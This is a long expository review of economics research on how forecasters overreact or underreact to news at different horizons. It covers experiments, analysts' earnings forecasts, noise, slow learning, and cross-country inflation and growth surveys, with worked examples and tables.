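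But the theory fits highly persistent series well. At a persistence of 1, it implies a response of 1 + θ to the latest value and −θ to the one before. People's responses of 1.16 and −0.19 match this closely, with a θ between 0.16 and 0.19. The long-run-mean model does not explain the negative response to the earlier value. People may well both exaggerate news and misjudge the mean, with the exaggeration most visible where there is little room to misjudge the mean.

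Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have developed a version called smooth diagnostic expectations, which does make overreaction depend on the horizon. People in their model compare their whole range of possible outcomes with the range they had before the news. Let R be the uncertainty (the variance) that remains after the news, as a share of the uncertainty before it. With bell-shaped distributions, people exaggerate the change in the rational forecast by the fraction

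θ · R / (1 + θ · (1 − R)).

When news settles a question almost completely, R is near 0 and people hardly exaggerate. R is near 1, and people exaggerate by the full θ, when news leaves them nearly as uncertain as before, as news about a distant date usually does. Bianchi and colleagues point out that the theory therefore implies stronger overreaction when signals are weaker and horizons longer, and that it implies people are too sure of their forecasts.

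Suppose the shock is 10, persistence is 0.6, and people compare their forecasts with those of one period earlier. R is then 0.74 at one period and almost 1 from five periods onwards. A one-period forecast of 7.6 requires a θ of 0.40. With that θ, the forecast is 1.27 times the rational one at one period and 1.40 times at five and ten. The excess falls from 1.6 points at one period to 0.3 at five and 0.02 at ten.

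This overreaction increases with the horizon only as a multiple of the rational response, and the multiple can never exceed 1 + θ. It is far too small to match the ten-period forecasts in the experiments, where people responded strongly to a value that justified almost no response. Using an earlier comparison date than last period would not solve the problem, because news would still affect the theory's ten-period forecast only through ρ¹⁰. The theory could fit better where people are also learning about the long-run mean, since news would then change the rational forecast for distant dates as well.

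### Responding too much to weak signals

In another explanation, weak signals also cause the most overreaction, but not because of representativeness. In many experiments, people change their minds too little after strong evidence and too much after weak evidence. They may be unsure how informative a signal is and so treat every signal as roughly medium in strength. Today's value is a strong signal about the next period and a weak one about the distant future, so this tendency would make people overreact more at longer horizons.

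Suppose that people's response to the latest value is halfway between the correct one, ρ^h, and some habitual response. If the habitual response is 1, meaning that they simply expect the latest value to continue, their forecast is

0.5 · ρ^h · x(t) + 0.5 · x(t).

This is the long-run-mean formula with w equal to 0.5, rearranged. The two explanations would then produce identical forecasts for every persistence and horizon, so no experiment that measures only the response to the latest value could tell them apart.

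If the habitual response is moderate, however, people should underreact to strong signals. With a habitual response of 0.5, the slope would be 0.65 when persistence is 0.8 and 0.75 when it is 1. The slopes in the experiment were 0.91 and 0.99. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction that people overreact to weak signals, but it shows no underreaction to strong ones.

The type of question also seems to matter. People who see a signal about a company tend to underreact when judging whether the company is in a good or bad state, but overreact when revising a forecast of its results. This difference would be expected if people start from the number they have just seen, but not if they follow a general rule about weak and strong signals.

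### Remembering similar times

Surveys show that forecasts move too little at short horizons and too much at long ones, and none of the explanations so far accounts for both. Bonaglia, d'Arienzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Volatility of Inflation Expectations and Interest Rates*, try to explain both by selective recall. They assume that people thinking about future inflation too easily recall whatever has happened often, as well as past episodes that resemble the present and what followed those episodes.

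In a simplified example, inflation usually runs at about 2%, is now 4%, and has a persistence of 0.8 a year. The best forecast is 3.6% for next year and 2.2% for ten years from now. A forecaster who remembers many ordinary years at 2% and some memorable ones at 4% might predict 3% for both. That is too low for next year, because memories of ordinary years pull the forecast down, and too high for ten years from now, because memories of the 4% years keep it up.

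Bonaglia and colleagues object that diagnostic expectations don't explain why overreaction appears at some horizons and not at others. Their model has only two free parameters, which both govern how similar a past episode must be to come to mind, and they report that it fits the pattern in banks' inflation forecasts. Afrouzi and colleagues' model can also produce underreaction, but only with an addition such as noise in the information people receive.

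Selective recall is harder to apply to the experiments, because participants could see all the past values on the screen. A similar bias might still arise through attention. A participant who sees a high value may look at the earlier peaks on the chart and neglect the rest, and would then overreact even if the series had no persistence.

The theory also predicts that higher persistence in the process pushes people toward underreaction and that higher volatility pushes them toward overreaction. In the experiments, overreaction shrank as persistence rose, which matches the direction of the first prediction. The experiments did not test the second, because the shocks had the same standard deviation of 20 in every condition.

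### Forecasters who knew every parameter

In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) found that students overreacted even when they were given the exact formula for the series and the value of every parameter. The 124 students, recruited at Osaka University in June 2024, had to answer questions about the formula correctly before they could start, and it stayed on their screens throughout. Ignorance of the process therefore can't explain their overreaction, as it might in the main experiments, where participants had to work out the persistence and mean for themselves.

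The series had a long-run mean of 75 and a persistence of either 0 or 0.6. In each of 40 periods, the students forecast the current value, which they couldn't yet see, and the next one. Half of them also received a private signal, equal to the current value plus a random error. The researchers measured implied persistence by how much the second forecast moved with the first:

| | True persistence 0 | True persistence 0.6 |
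|---|---|---|
| Implied persistence, no signal | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Implied persistence, private signal | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Error-on-revision slope, no signal | −0.68 | −0.38 |
| Error-on-revision slope, private signal | −0.31 | −0.32 |

Overreaction was again stronger for the less persistent series, but only among students without a signal. The slope of −0.68 needs some caution because, with a persistence of 0, a rational forecaster would never revise, and purely random forecasts would give a slope of about −0.5. As in economic surveys, the students with private signals overreacted individually, but their consensus (median) forecast underreacted.

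In the version revised in July 2026, Duffy and colleagues conclude that people overreact mainly because they overestimate persistence. They compared this explanation with diagnostic expectations, which predict no overreaction when persistence is zero, and with overconfidence, in which people trust their private signal too much. Overconfidence can't explain why students without a signal overreacted. Among students who had a signal and overreacted, the researchers attribute 80% of cases to overestimated persistence, alone or together with overconfidence, and 13% to overconfidence alone. One result counts against overestimated persistence as the only cause. In their theory, if people with a private signal only overestimate persistence, their error-on-revision slope should be zero for a series with zero persistence, but it was −0.31.

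They did not test the long-run-mean model as a rival explanation. The students' forecasts implied a mean between 74 and 75, close to the true value, which rules out a constant error in their idea of the mean. But Afrouzi and colleagues had proposed that people's idea of the mean rises and falls with the latest value, and such errors would average out to roughly zero.

The students' two forecasts offer a better test. When the persistence is 0, the rational forecast for every future period is the mean. Students who know this but misjudge the mean will give the same number for both periods, so the slope of the second forecast on the first should be 1. If they instead think the persistence is 0.64, the slope should be 0.64. Among students without a signal, it was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.81). This favours a mistake about persistence, though random variation in the first forecast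 would also pull the slope below 1.

It is puzzling that people would overestimate a persistence printed on their screens, or overreact after the researchers had told them the mean. In both cases they seem to understand the rule but still put too much weight on the number they have just seen. The students forecast no more than two periods beyond the last value they knew, so their answers are little help in judging how this effect changes with distance, which is what matters for long-range forecasts. In the example with a shock of 10, the excess at two periods is 2.6 points if people have the wrong mean and 2.2 if they have the wrong persistence. At ten periods, it is 4.0 points with the wrong mean and 0.6 with the wrong persistence.

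## Noise and slow learning as other readings of the evidence, 2021 to 2024

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence for overreaction at long horizons comes from negative slopes in regressions of forecast errors on forecast revisions. These slopes can be negative even when nobody overreacts. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) showed that random variation in forecasts can make them negative at long horizons. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) showed that even forecasters who learn optimally from the data may make predictable errors for decades if they start with a mistaken view of the long run.

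### A negative slope from noise alone

Forecast noise is random variation in forecasts that reflects neither information nor systematic bias. Two analysts with the same information often give different numbers, and the same analyst might give a different number on another day.

Suppose a forecaster's best ten-year growth forecast is 2% every year, but she reports either 1.8% or 2.2% at random, with equal probability. When she moves from 1.8% to 2.2%, she raises her forecast by 0.4 points and is on average 0.2 points too high. When she moves back, she is on average 0.2 points too low. When she repeats her last forecast, the revision is zero and her errors average out. Her error-on-revision slope is −0.2/0.4, or −0.5, although she never responded to news.

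Most forecasters respond to some real news as well. Suppose that

reported forecast = rational forecast + noise,

where the noise has variance N and is independent from one survey to the next. Let V be the variance of the justified revisions. Then

revision = justified revision + new noise − old noise,

error = unforeseeable surprise − new noise.

The three parts of the revision are unrelated, so its variance is V + 2N. The revision and the error have only the new noise in common, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −N. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the explanatory variable, which gives

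slope = −N / (V + 2N).

At a short horizon, V might be 1 and N 0.1, which gives a slope of −0.08. Justified revisions shrink as the horizon lengthens, so at a long horizon V might be only 0.04. If N is 0.3 there, the slope is −0.47 without any overreaction. Even if N stayed at 0.1, the slope would be −0.42.

Noise can also hide underreaction. If the same forecasters make only 80% of each justified revision, the slope is +0.07 at the short horizon and −0.47 at the long one. A researcher would then find underreaction at the short horizon and overreaction at the long one, even though the forecasters underreact at both. De Silva and Thesmar call this a mechanical reversal of the sign, and Halperin and Mazlish report the same pattern for economic forecasts.

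Noise alone cannot make the slope fall below −0.5, however large N is, unless the later forecast is noisier than the earlier one. An estimate well below −0.5 therefore needs another explanation. This limit doesn't apply to slopes measured in standard deviations, such as those of Halperin and Mazlish.

### How noisy analysts' forecasts are

In their working paper, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) set out to measure the noise in analysts' forecasts. They collected forecasts of earnings per share one, two and three years ahead for American non-financial companies from 1990 to 2020, and used the median of those issued within 45 days of a company's annual results. They then trained several statistical methods on the previous five years of accounting and stock market data and used them to forecast the same earnings.

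These are the average squared errors, as a percentage of average squared earnings per share:

| | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0 | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| Assuming no change in earnings | 20.1 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Random forest | 15.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Random forest that also uses analysts' forecasts | 10.0 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

(A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.)

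Analysts forecast earnings one year ahead much more accurately than statistical methods do. At horizons of two years or more, they are less accurate than every statistical method tested, and even less accurate than simply assuming that earnings will not change.

de Silva and Thesmar split the difference in accuracy into three parts:

analysts' squared error − statistical squared error = bias + noise − information advantage.

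They first used the statistical methods to predict both earnings and the analysts' forecasts from public data. The average squared gap between the two predictions is the bias. The part of the analysts' forecasts that the methods could not predict must be private information or noise. Actual earnings should tend to move with private information, so the part that doesn't move with earnings is noise.

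Averaged over seven statistical methods, bias rose from 2.4 at one year to 11.4 at two and 12.6 at three, in the same units as the table. Noise rose from 1.6 to 5.2 and then 8.7. Three-year forecasts exist mainly for larger, older and more profitable companies, but bias and noise also rose among companies with forecasts at all three horizons. In the working paper, de Silva and Thesmar estimated the information advantage at about 5 at every horizon. In the published version, they found that it decays rapidly, while noise and bias still increase strongly.

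Noise is substantial, but bias is larger at every horizon. That bias may reflect overreaction, but it also includes plain optimism, and the method can't separate the two.

Some of what the method counts as noise could be overreaction. The method assumes that analysts give their private information the right weight. Suppose the true value of that information is 4 in these units, analysts respond to it 1.5 times as strongly as they should, and there is no noise. The method would then give an information advantage of 6 and noise of 3. de Silva and Thesmar tried a version that allows for this. In it, analysts seemed to weigh private information about right at short horizons and too heavily at long ones. Noise still increased with the horizon, but less steeply. They left this version out of their main results because it also assumes that the number of analysts who follow a company is unrelated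 to the private information, and they were not confident about that.

### A noisy starting point

Noise increases with the horizon, which is odd. If forecasters misjudge a company's current state by a random amount but know that its earnings return to a mean, their distant forecasts should contain almost no noise. De Silva and Thesmar point out that the simplest models of diagnostic expectations, overconfidence and limited attention all imply that noise fades with the horizon. Overestimating persistence makes the noise fade more slowly, but it still fades. A mistaken long-run mean, as in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, can make errors grow with the horizon, but not by enough to match the data.

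In their own model, people mix the rational forecast with a mental default, a rough number that comes to mind without much analysis:

forecast = m · rational forecast + (1 − m) · default.

The default contains some fixed optimism, some weight on current earnings and a large random part. People rely on the default more when even the best forecast would be inaccurate, so m falls with the horizon, from an estimated 0.95 at one year to 0.85 at two and 0.78 at three. With these weights, the model reproduces the rise in bias and noise, except for noise at three years.

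Noise and overreaction are compatible explanations in this model. Because the default depends partly on current earnings, an analyst who relies on it more at long horizons is also swayed more by the latest earnings figure, much like the participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments.

### Sensible forecasters with the wrong history

Farmer and colleagues make a different objection. Researchers who test whether forecasters are rational usually assume that the forecasters know the true process, including its persistence, but real forecasters have to learn it from the data as they go.

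In a 2021 working paper, revised in 2023, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson use interest rates as one example. In 1951, American forecasters had good reason to think that changes in interest rates were mostly temporary. Apart from wars, the country had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history, and the yield on long-term British government bonds had stayed at or below 6% since 1727. Rates then climbed for three decades and fell for most of the next four. Forecasters who expected a return to normal kept being wrong in the same direction, and their forecasts underreacted.

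The other example is economic growth, where the error is overreaction. These are the error-on-revision slopes for growth forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, from 1976 to 2019, next to those of simulated forecasters who learn by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence:

| | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
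|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.63 | −1.46 |
| Simulated forecasters | 0.06 | −0.76 | −0.11 | −0.78 | −1.22 |

The CBO's last two slopes are more than two standard errors below −0.5, so noise alone is unlikely to explain them. But they are estimated from only about four decades of annual forecasts, and the slope drops from +0.50 to −1.63 when the horizon lengthens by one year, which suggests that the individual estimates are unreliable.

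After the recession of 2008 and 2009, the CBO expected unusually fast growth, which would make sense if the economy were going to return to its earlier path, but actual growth was modest. It is hard to learn whether a recession does lasting damage, because a permanent loss and a slow recovery look alike for years.

The match in the table is loose, and Farmer and colleagues chose the simulated forecasters' starting beliefs to fit the CBO's errors. They defend these starting beliefs as reasonable because the beliefs covered a wide range of possibilities. For interest rates, they also tried much less certain starting beliefs, and the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

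They then simulated 500 histories of an interest rate, each almost 70 years long, for which they knew the true values. Forecasters whose starting beliefs were centred on those values had slopes of about zero. Those who initially believed persistence was too low underreacted, and were still far from the truth at the end. Those who initially believed it was far too high (0.95 a quarter, when it was 0.1) overreacted, with slopes between −0.52 and −0.55. The simulated forecasts went only three quarters ahead, and the overreaction did not get stronger with the horizon.

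It can, though, even if people's beliefs are centred on the truth. Suppose forecasters have good reason to think that the persistence of a series is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely. After a shock of 10 to a series at its mean, their best forecast is the average of the forecasts that the three values would justify:

| | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified if persistence is 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
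| Justified if persistence is 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Justified if persistence is 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.07 |
| Best forecast for someone who can't tell | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.38 |

Suppose economists establish decades later that persistence was 0.6 all along. The one-period forecast was exactly right, but the five-period forecast was 1.8 times what it should have been, and the ten-period forecast 6 times. The slopes would be 0, −0.44 and −0.84, and the economists would conclude that people overreact more at longer horizons. Yet nobody could have done better at the time. If persistence had turned out to be 0.8, the same forecasts would have looked like underreaction. Because economists observe only one history, an unlucky guess about the long run looks the same to them as a bias.

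Slow learning is a less plausible explanation for some of the other evidence. Farmer and colleagues note that people should learn quickly about series that are not very persistent, but participants in experiments overreacted most to those series. The students in Duffy and colleagues' study overreacted even though they had nothing left to learn about the process. Analysts who forecast company growth can learn from the records of thousands of companies, whereas the CBO has only the record of the American economy.

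### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test the noise explanation by predicting forecast errors from past outcomes instead of past forecasts. The coin-tossing forecaster's errors are unrelated to last year's growth, so if forecasts tend to be too high after several good years, noise can't be the reason. In the experiments of Afrouzi and colleagues, the latest value did predict errors, and the market-wide LTG forecasts passed a similar test. But forecasters who have learned to overestimate the persistence of growth would also be too optimistic after good years, so the test can't rule out slow learning. It also misses overreaction to news that has not yet affected outcomes, such as a new invention.

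Averaging across forecasters helps if each person's noise is independent. With 25 forecasters, the long-horizon noise of 0.3 in the earlier example falls to 0.012, and the slope of the average forecast is −0.19 instead of −0.47. But de Silva and Thesmar estimate that even with unlimited analysts, noise at three years would fall by only about half, from 6.5 to 3.2. If half the noise in the example is common to everyone, averaging brings the slope only to −0.44. A negative slope in an average forecast, such as researchers have for ten-year economic forecasts, therefore rules out most private noise as the cause, but not shared noise. Averaging also doesn't help with slow learning, because everyone has learned from the same history.

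Researchers can also compare forecasters' disagreement at different horizons. If private noise causes the steeper slopes at long horizons, disagreement there should be large compared with the size of justified revisions. Among analysts, de Silva and Thesmar found that disagreement increased with the horizon and was about as large as their estimates of noise, which supports their view. But forecasters may also disagree because they have lasting differences of opinion about the long run. Farmer and colleagues cite work by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that economic forecasters disagreed most about the long run and that their disagreements persisted. Someone who is always half a point above the rest adds to disagreement but not to revisions. If deviations at successive surveys have a correlation of 0.9, noise of 0.3 affects the slope only as much as independent noise of 0.03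 would, and the slope is −0.30. Researchers therefore have reason to check whether the same people stay high or low. Disagreement also doesn't capture noise that all forecasters share.

The hardest check to pass is an out-of-sample test, in which the researcher estimates a correction from data up to a given date and applies it to later forecasts. If the correction makes those forecasts more accurate, forecasters were ignoring something they could have known. If it doesn't, slow learning becomes more plausible, although the correction may also fail because there were too few data to estimate it well. Farmer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in which past forecast revisions helped explain errors in hindsight but made predictions worse when the researchers used them in real time.

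Analysts' forecasts do badly on this test. The random forest used only earlier data, and its squared errors were 29% smaller than the analysts' at two years and 41% smaller at three. Assuming that earnings would stay the same also beat the analysts, and anyone could have done that in 1990, even without such methods. Slow learning is therefore a poor explanation for the analysts' errors, at least at these horizons. The test doesn't show whether their problem was noise, overreaction or optimism, because a statistical forecast would beat forecasts with any of these flaws.

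### How much of a revision to believe

Someone who only wants to use a long-range forecast should discount a revision even if noise is the only problem. With the long-horizon values of 0.04 and 0.3, after a one-point rise in the forecast, the outcome is on average 0.47 points below the new forecast and 0.53 above the old one. The best estimate is close to the midpoint because both forecasts are noisy estimates of a number that has hardly changed. With the short-horizon values of 1 and 0.1, the best estimate is 92% of the way from the old forecast to the new one.

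Overreaction can call for a much larger discount. Carla, who raised her estimate of the long-run mean after a single shock, had a slope of −0.98 at ten periods, so one should ignore almost all of her revision. Averaging more forecasts reduces private noise, but if the forecasters have all exaggerated the same news, the average will be exaggerated too. Slow learning has no reliable discount, because nobody knows in advance whether forecasters will revise their view of the long run too much or too little.

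## Economic forecasts up to ten years ahead, 2020 to 2025

How well economists respond to news may depend on how old the news is as well as how far ahead they are forecasting. Suppose a recession begins in January 2030, and an economist immediately forecasts the unemployment rate for October. Her horizon is three quarters and the news is fresh. If she forecasts the October 2031 rate in January 2031, her horizon is still three quarters, but the news is a year old. If she forecasts the 2038 rate in January 2030, the news is fresh but the horizon is long.

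Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, kept the horizon at three quarters and tracked how forecast errors changed in the quarters after a shock. They used median forecasts of unemployment and inflation from a US survey of professional forecasters from 1968 to 2017. They also estimated two shocks from economic data, one that accounts for most of the business-cycle swings in unemployment and one that does the same for inflation. After a shock that raised unemployment, forecasts were at first too low. Unemployment then returned to normal, but forecasters kept expecting it to be high. Measured by the date of the outcome, the average error changed sign about four quarters after the shock for unemployment and about six quarters after it for inflation. Because the forecasts were made three quarters before the outcome, forecasters began to overshoot on unemployment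 only about one quarter after the shock.

Angeletos and colleagues think the median forecast moves too little at first because each forecaster sees only part of the news. In their account, it overshoots once the news has spread because forecasters also overestimate how long the effects will last. The evidence is weaker for inflation, where the overshooting almost disappeared when the researchers identified the shock differently.

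They also looked at the forecasts people made right after a shock for each of the next four quarters. Forecasters adjusted all of these too little, but they expected the effect on unemployment to fade more slowly than it did. Finding out whether the forecasts eventually become too high would require a survey with a much longer horizon.

### Forecasts for 89 countries

Halperin and Mazlish used one from the firm Consensus Economics, which asks banks, consultancies and other companies about the current year, each of the next five years, and the average of years six to ten. The data begin in 1989 for the G7 countries and later for most others. They compared the average forecasts of GDP growth, inflation, consumption growth and investment growth with what happened, leaving out outcomes from 2020 onwards because of the pandemic. At each horizon, they estimated how the forecast error depended on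 the latest revision and on the forecast at the previous survey, with everything measured in standard deviations:

| Years ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on revision | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Slope on earlier forecast | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.44 |

The −0.44 means that growth or inflation will on average fall short of the forecast by 0.44 standard deviations if the previous forecast for years six to ten was one standard deviation higher than usual for that country and the latest revision was ordinary.

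Forecasts for the current year clearly underreact to news. Halperin and Mazlish say that forecasts one year ahead do too, but the slope of 0.04 is only about one standard error above zero. From two years ahead, all the slopes are negative and statistically significant. They steepen slowly between two and five years, then more than double for years six to ten. The pattern is similar for each of the four variables, for advanced and emerging economies, and in both halves of the data.

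### Why the last slopes are so steep

Some of the final jump probably arises because the survey asks about single years up to the fifth and then about a five-year average, which varies much less because good and bad years partly cancel. Suppose a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the years are independent, the five-year average has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A forecast that is 0.2 points too high is then off by 0.10 standard deviations for a single year and by 0.22 for the average. That alone would turn −0.10 into −0.22. If good years tend to follow good years, averaging removes less of the variation and explains less of the jump.

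Measuring in standard deviations also changes which mistakes produce a steep slope. In points, the slope approaches −1 at long horizons for both Ben, who overestimates persistence, and Carla, who misjudges the long-run mean. In standard deviations, it compares the unwarranted part of a typical revision with a typical forecast error, so it fades if the excess in points fades. Suppose growth has a yearly persistence of 0.6. Ana still makes every forecast 1.5 times as large as it should be, Ben still thinks persistence is 0.8, and Carla moves her idea of the long-run mean by 30% of the latest deviation. Their standardised slopes on revisions would be:

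| Years ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (exaggerates the news) | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Ben (wrong persistence) | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Carla (wrong long-run mean) | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

Only Carla's slope keeps getting steeper. This supports Halperin and Mazlish's conclusion that their results don't fit models in which people simply exaggerate news or overestimate persistence, and better fit the long-run-mean model that Afrouzi and colleagues tested in the laboratory. But nearly all of the last increase in steepness comes from averaging, since Carla's excess in points hardly grows after the fifth year. The same may be true of real forecasters, so the doubling from −0.10 to −0.21 doesn't show that forecasts for years six to ten were twice as wrong as those for year five.

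### Correcting forecasts in advance

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that slopes like these are weak evidence against rational forecasting, because researchers estimate them with hindsight. They ask for an out-of-sample test that corrects forecasts using only earlier data.

Correcting each American forecast three quarters ahead, using the slope from a regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions, would have increased the squared error by 12% for real GDP growth and 25% for unemployment. For consumer price inflation, the correction would have reduced the squared error by 1.5%, with most of the reduction coming in 2021 and 2022.

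The GDP correction helped for a time after the 2008 financial crisis, then made little difference until the pandemic. Because forecasters had underreacted in the past, the correction lowered their already pessimistic 2020 forecasts further, just before the economy rebounded faster than forecasters expected. Interest rates were an exception, and correcting forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's main rate reduced their squared error by 20%. Eva and Winkler think this is mainly because forecasters kept failing to predict the long decline in interest rates, not because they misjudged news.

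Halperin and Mazlish applied a similar test at longer horizons, using both of their slopes:

corrected forecast = forecast + b₁ · revision + b₂ · earlier forecast.

All variables are again measured in standard deviations. If the latest revision and the earlier forecast for years six to ten are each one standard deviation above normal, the rule lowers the forecast by 0.65 standard deviations, because the slopes are −0.21 and −0.44. If both are normal, the rule does not change the forecast.

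For the current year, the rule reduced the squared error by only 2.1%, which is close to what Eva and Winkler would expect. The reduction was 11.0% one year ahead, between 16% and 18% at two to five years, and 22.4% at six to ten years. Reducing the squared error by 22.4% makes the typical error about 12% smaller, which is a useful improvement for a rule that uses no information about the economy except what forecasters have said about it.

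These gains call for caution because, like the main results, they exclude the pandemic, when the short-horizon correction for American GDP failed badly. At the longest horizon, the rule may also have used information that was not yet available. A forecaster in 2005 could not yet know the outcome of any forecast for years six to ten made after 1994. Halperin and Mazlish say that their rule uses only information available at the time, but they describe the cut-off by when people made the forecasts, not when the outcomes became known. If they included errors that nobody could yet have calculated, the 22.4% is too high. It would also be useful to know whether predicting each country's past average would have done as well.

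### Inflation forecasts that carried no information

Bonaglia and colleagues used inflation forecasts from the same survey for 18 advanced economies, made between 1989 and early 2022. They measured everything in percentage points, which makes the results easier to interpret, and first regressed forecast errors on the forecasts.

A slope of −1 in this regression means that changes in the forecast do not predict changes in inflation. For example, if a country's inflation averages 2% whether the forecast was 2% or 3%, the average errors are 0 and −1, so the slope is −1. If the slope is −0.36, each extra point in the forecast goes with 0.64 points of extra inflation. If it is below −1, inflation tends to be lower when forecasters expect it to be higher.

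| Years ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of errors on forecasts | 0.04 | −0.36 | −1.00 | −1.11 | −1.66 | −1.21 |
| Extra inflation per extra point forecast | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.66 | −0.21 |
| Slope of errors on past inflation | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

The regressions compare each country with its own average, so forecasters may still have known which countries tend to have high inflation. But they could not tell two or more years ahead when a country's inflation would be above or below its average.

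Overreaction to news that turned out to be irrelevant would produce a slope of −1. The slopes of −1.66 and −1.21 are lower, although the −1.21 is only about two standard errors below −1. Something else must have pushed them down, possibly the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Forecasters in the 2010s expected low inflation and then saw some of the highest in decades. Bonaglia and colleagues included the years of the surge, whereas Halperin and Mazlish stopped before 2020. Nobody in 2015 could reasonably have foreseen the surge, so the two slopes probably exaggerate the bias.

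They then split the forecast into the revision over the past year and the forecast a year earlier. At six to ten years, the slope was −1.12 on the revision and −0.99 on the earlier forecast, both clearly significant. For the current year and the next, the slope on revisions was positive but not significant, so the evidence here for underreaction at short horizons is only suggestive.

The results depend on including the earlier forecast. When Bonaglia and colleagues used revisions alone, as in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's original test, none of the slopes from two years onwards was statistically significant. Revisions alone can produce a slope of zero even if long-range forecasts are worthless. Suppose inflation always averages 2%. One group of forecasters raises its forecast from 2% to 3%, and another cuts its forecast from 4% to 3%. Both end up one point too high, so the upward and downward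 revisions are followed by the same error, and the slope is zero. Including the earlier forecast lets the researcher see that the second group started too high and didn't cut its forecast enough.

Such corrections were common. When a forecast for five years ahead was one point higher than usual, forecasters lowered it by an average of 0.82 points over the next four years. For forecasts six to ten years ahead, the average reduction was almost the whole point. Forecasters often made these revisions well before anyone knew the outcome.

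### Whether bond investors made the same mistake

If investors expect too much inflation, they demand yields that are too high, and lenders do better than they expected at the expense of borrowers. Bonaglia and colleagues found that when expected inflation over the next five years was one percentage point higher, the real yield on a five-year bond (its yield minus actual inflation) was about 0.8 percentage points a year higher than expected at the start.

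This largely repeats the result about forecasts rather than adding separate evidence about investors. The expected real yield is the bond's yield minus forecast inflation, and the actual real yield is the same yield minus actual inflation, so the difference between them is the inflation forecast error with its sign reversed. Even if investors' own expectations had been good, the regression result would have been much the same.

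Returns from selling bonds before they mature are more informative because they depend on later market prices. Bonaglia and colleagues calculated how much more long bonds earned per year than one-year bonds, on average, over the following two years. After adjusting for the level and slope of the yield curve, they found that one extra percentage point of expected inflation predicted an extra return of 0.4 points a year on three-year bonds, 0.9 on five-year bonds and 3.3 on bonds of six to ten years.

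The prices of long bonds respond more to any change in yields. That was enough to explain the similar pattern in d'Arienzo's results, but it isn't enough here, because the effects are about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 after dividing by the years left to maturity when the investor sells. The direction also fits overreaction, unlike in d'Arienzo's data, where low returns followed upward revisions.

Investors may still have wanted a larger premium when expected inflation was high, perhaps because future inflation was then more uncertain. The shape of the yield curve captures some, but not necessarily all, changes in the premium. High inflation forecasts were also more common early in the period, before a long fall in interest rates made almost any long bond a good investment.

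If the forecasts reflect what lenders and borrowers believe, errors in them can be fairly expensive for borrowers. Bonaglia and colleagues estimate that an extra percentage point of expected inflation adds about $360 to the real cost of repaying a one-year loan of $100,000, and about $6,000 for a ten-year loan. A household that takes out a long fixed-rate mortgage when everyone expects high inflation could overpay for years if inflation turns out lower than expected.

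### Noise, uncertainty and a short history

Random noise in forecasts can also make slopes more negative at long horizons. Halperin and Mazlish checked for this by measuring disagreement among forecasters. In their data, disagreement was slightly larger one year ahead than for the current year and then tended to shrink, whereas de Silva and Thesmar had found that disagreement among stock analysts grew with the horizon.

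This is reassuring but not conclusive. Justified revisions also shrink as the horizon lengthens, so noise that shrinks more slowly could still make the slopes steeper. Disagreement also doesn't measure any noise that forecasters share.

The last row of the inflation table is a better check because it uses past inflation in place of past forecasts. When a country's inflation over the previous two years was one point above its average, forecasts for years six to ten were about half a point too high. Random forecast errors should be unrelated to past inflation, so they cannot explain this result, which is the strongest evidence in either study that long-range forecasts are too sensitive to recent events.

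Forecasters might still have been reasonable given what they knew. Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026), in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, show that people who update their beliefs correctly, but don't know how persistent a series is, may underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones. Suppose persistence is actually 0.65 in the earlier example, where forecasters think it is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. After a shock of 10, they forecast 6.0 for the next year, which is too low (6.5 would be right), and 0.38 for ten years ahead, which is too high (0.13 would be right). The reversal that surveys show therefore doesn't require a psychological bias. *Expectation and Confusion* offers a related account, in which rational forecasters can't fully separate lasting trends from temporary cycles.

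Flynn and colleagues may well be partly right. But if uncertainty were the whole explanation, some countries would probably have turned out more persistent than forecasters expected and others less, so many of the errors would cancel in a sample of 89 countries. Uncertainty alone could produce the pattern in both rich and emerging economies only if forecasters happened to err in the same direction in many countries. That could happen, because countries share recessions and forecasters everywhere learn from much the same history.

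The data also cover a short period. Halperin and Mazlish have 3,221 observations for years six to ten, but the outcomes between 1995 and 2019 span only five separate five-year periods. The 2008 financial crisis hit many countries at the same time, so the errors in forecasts that missed it are far from independent. When they dropped every forecast made before 2008 for that year or later, they still found all the main patterns. But this left 793 observations for years six to ten, all from surveys before about 1998 or after the crisis had begun.

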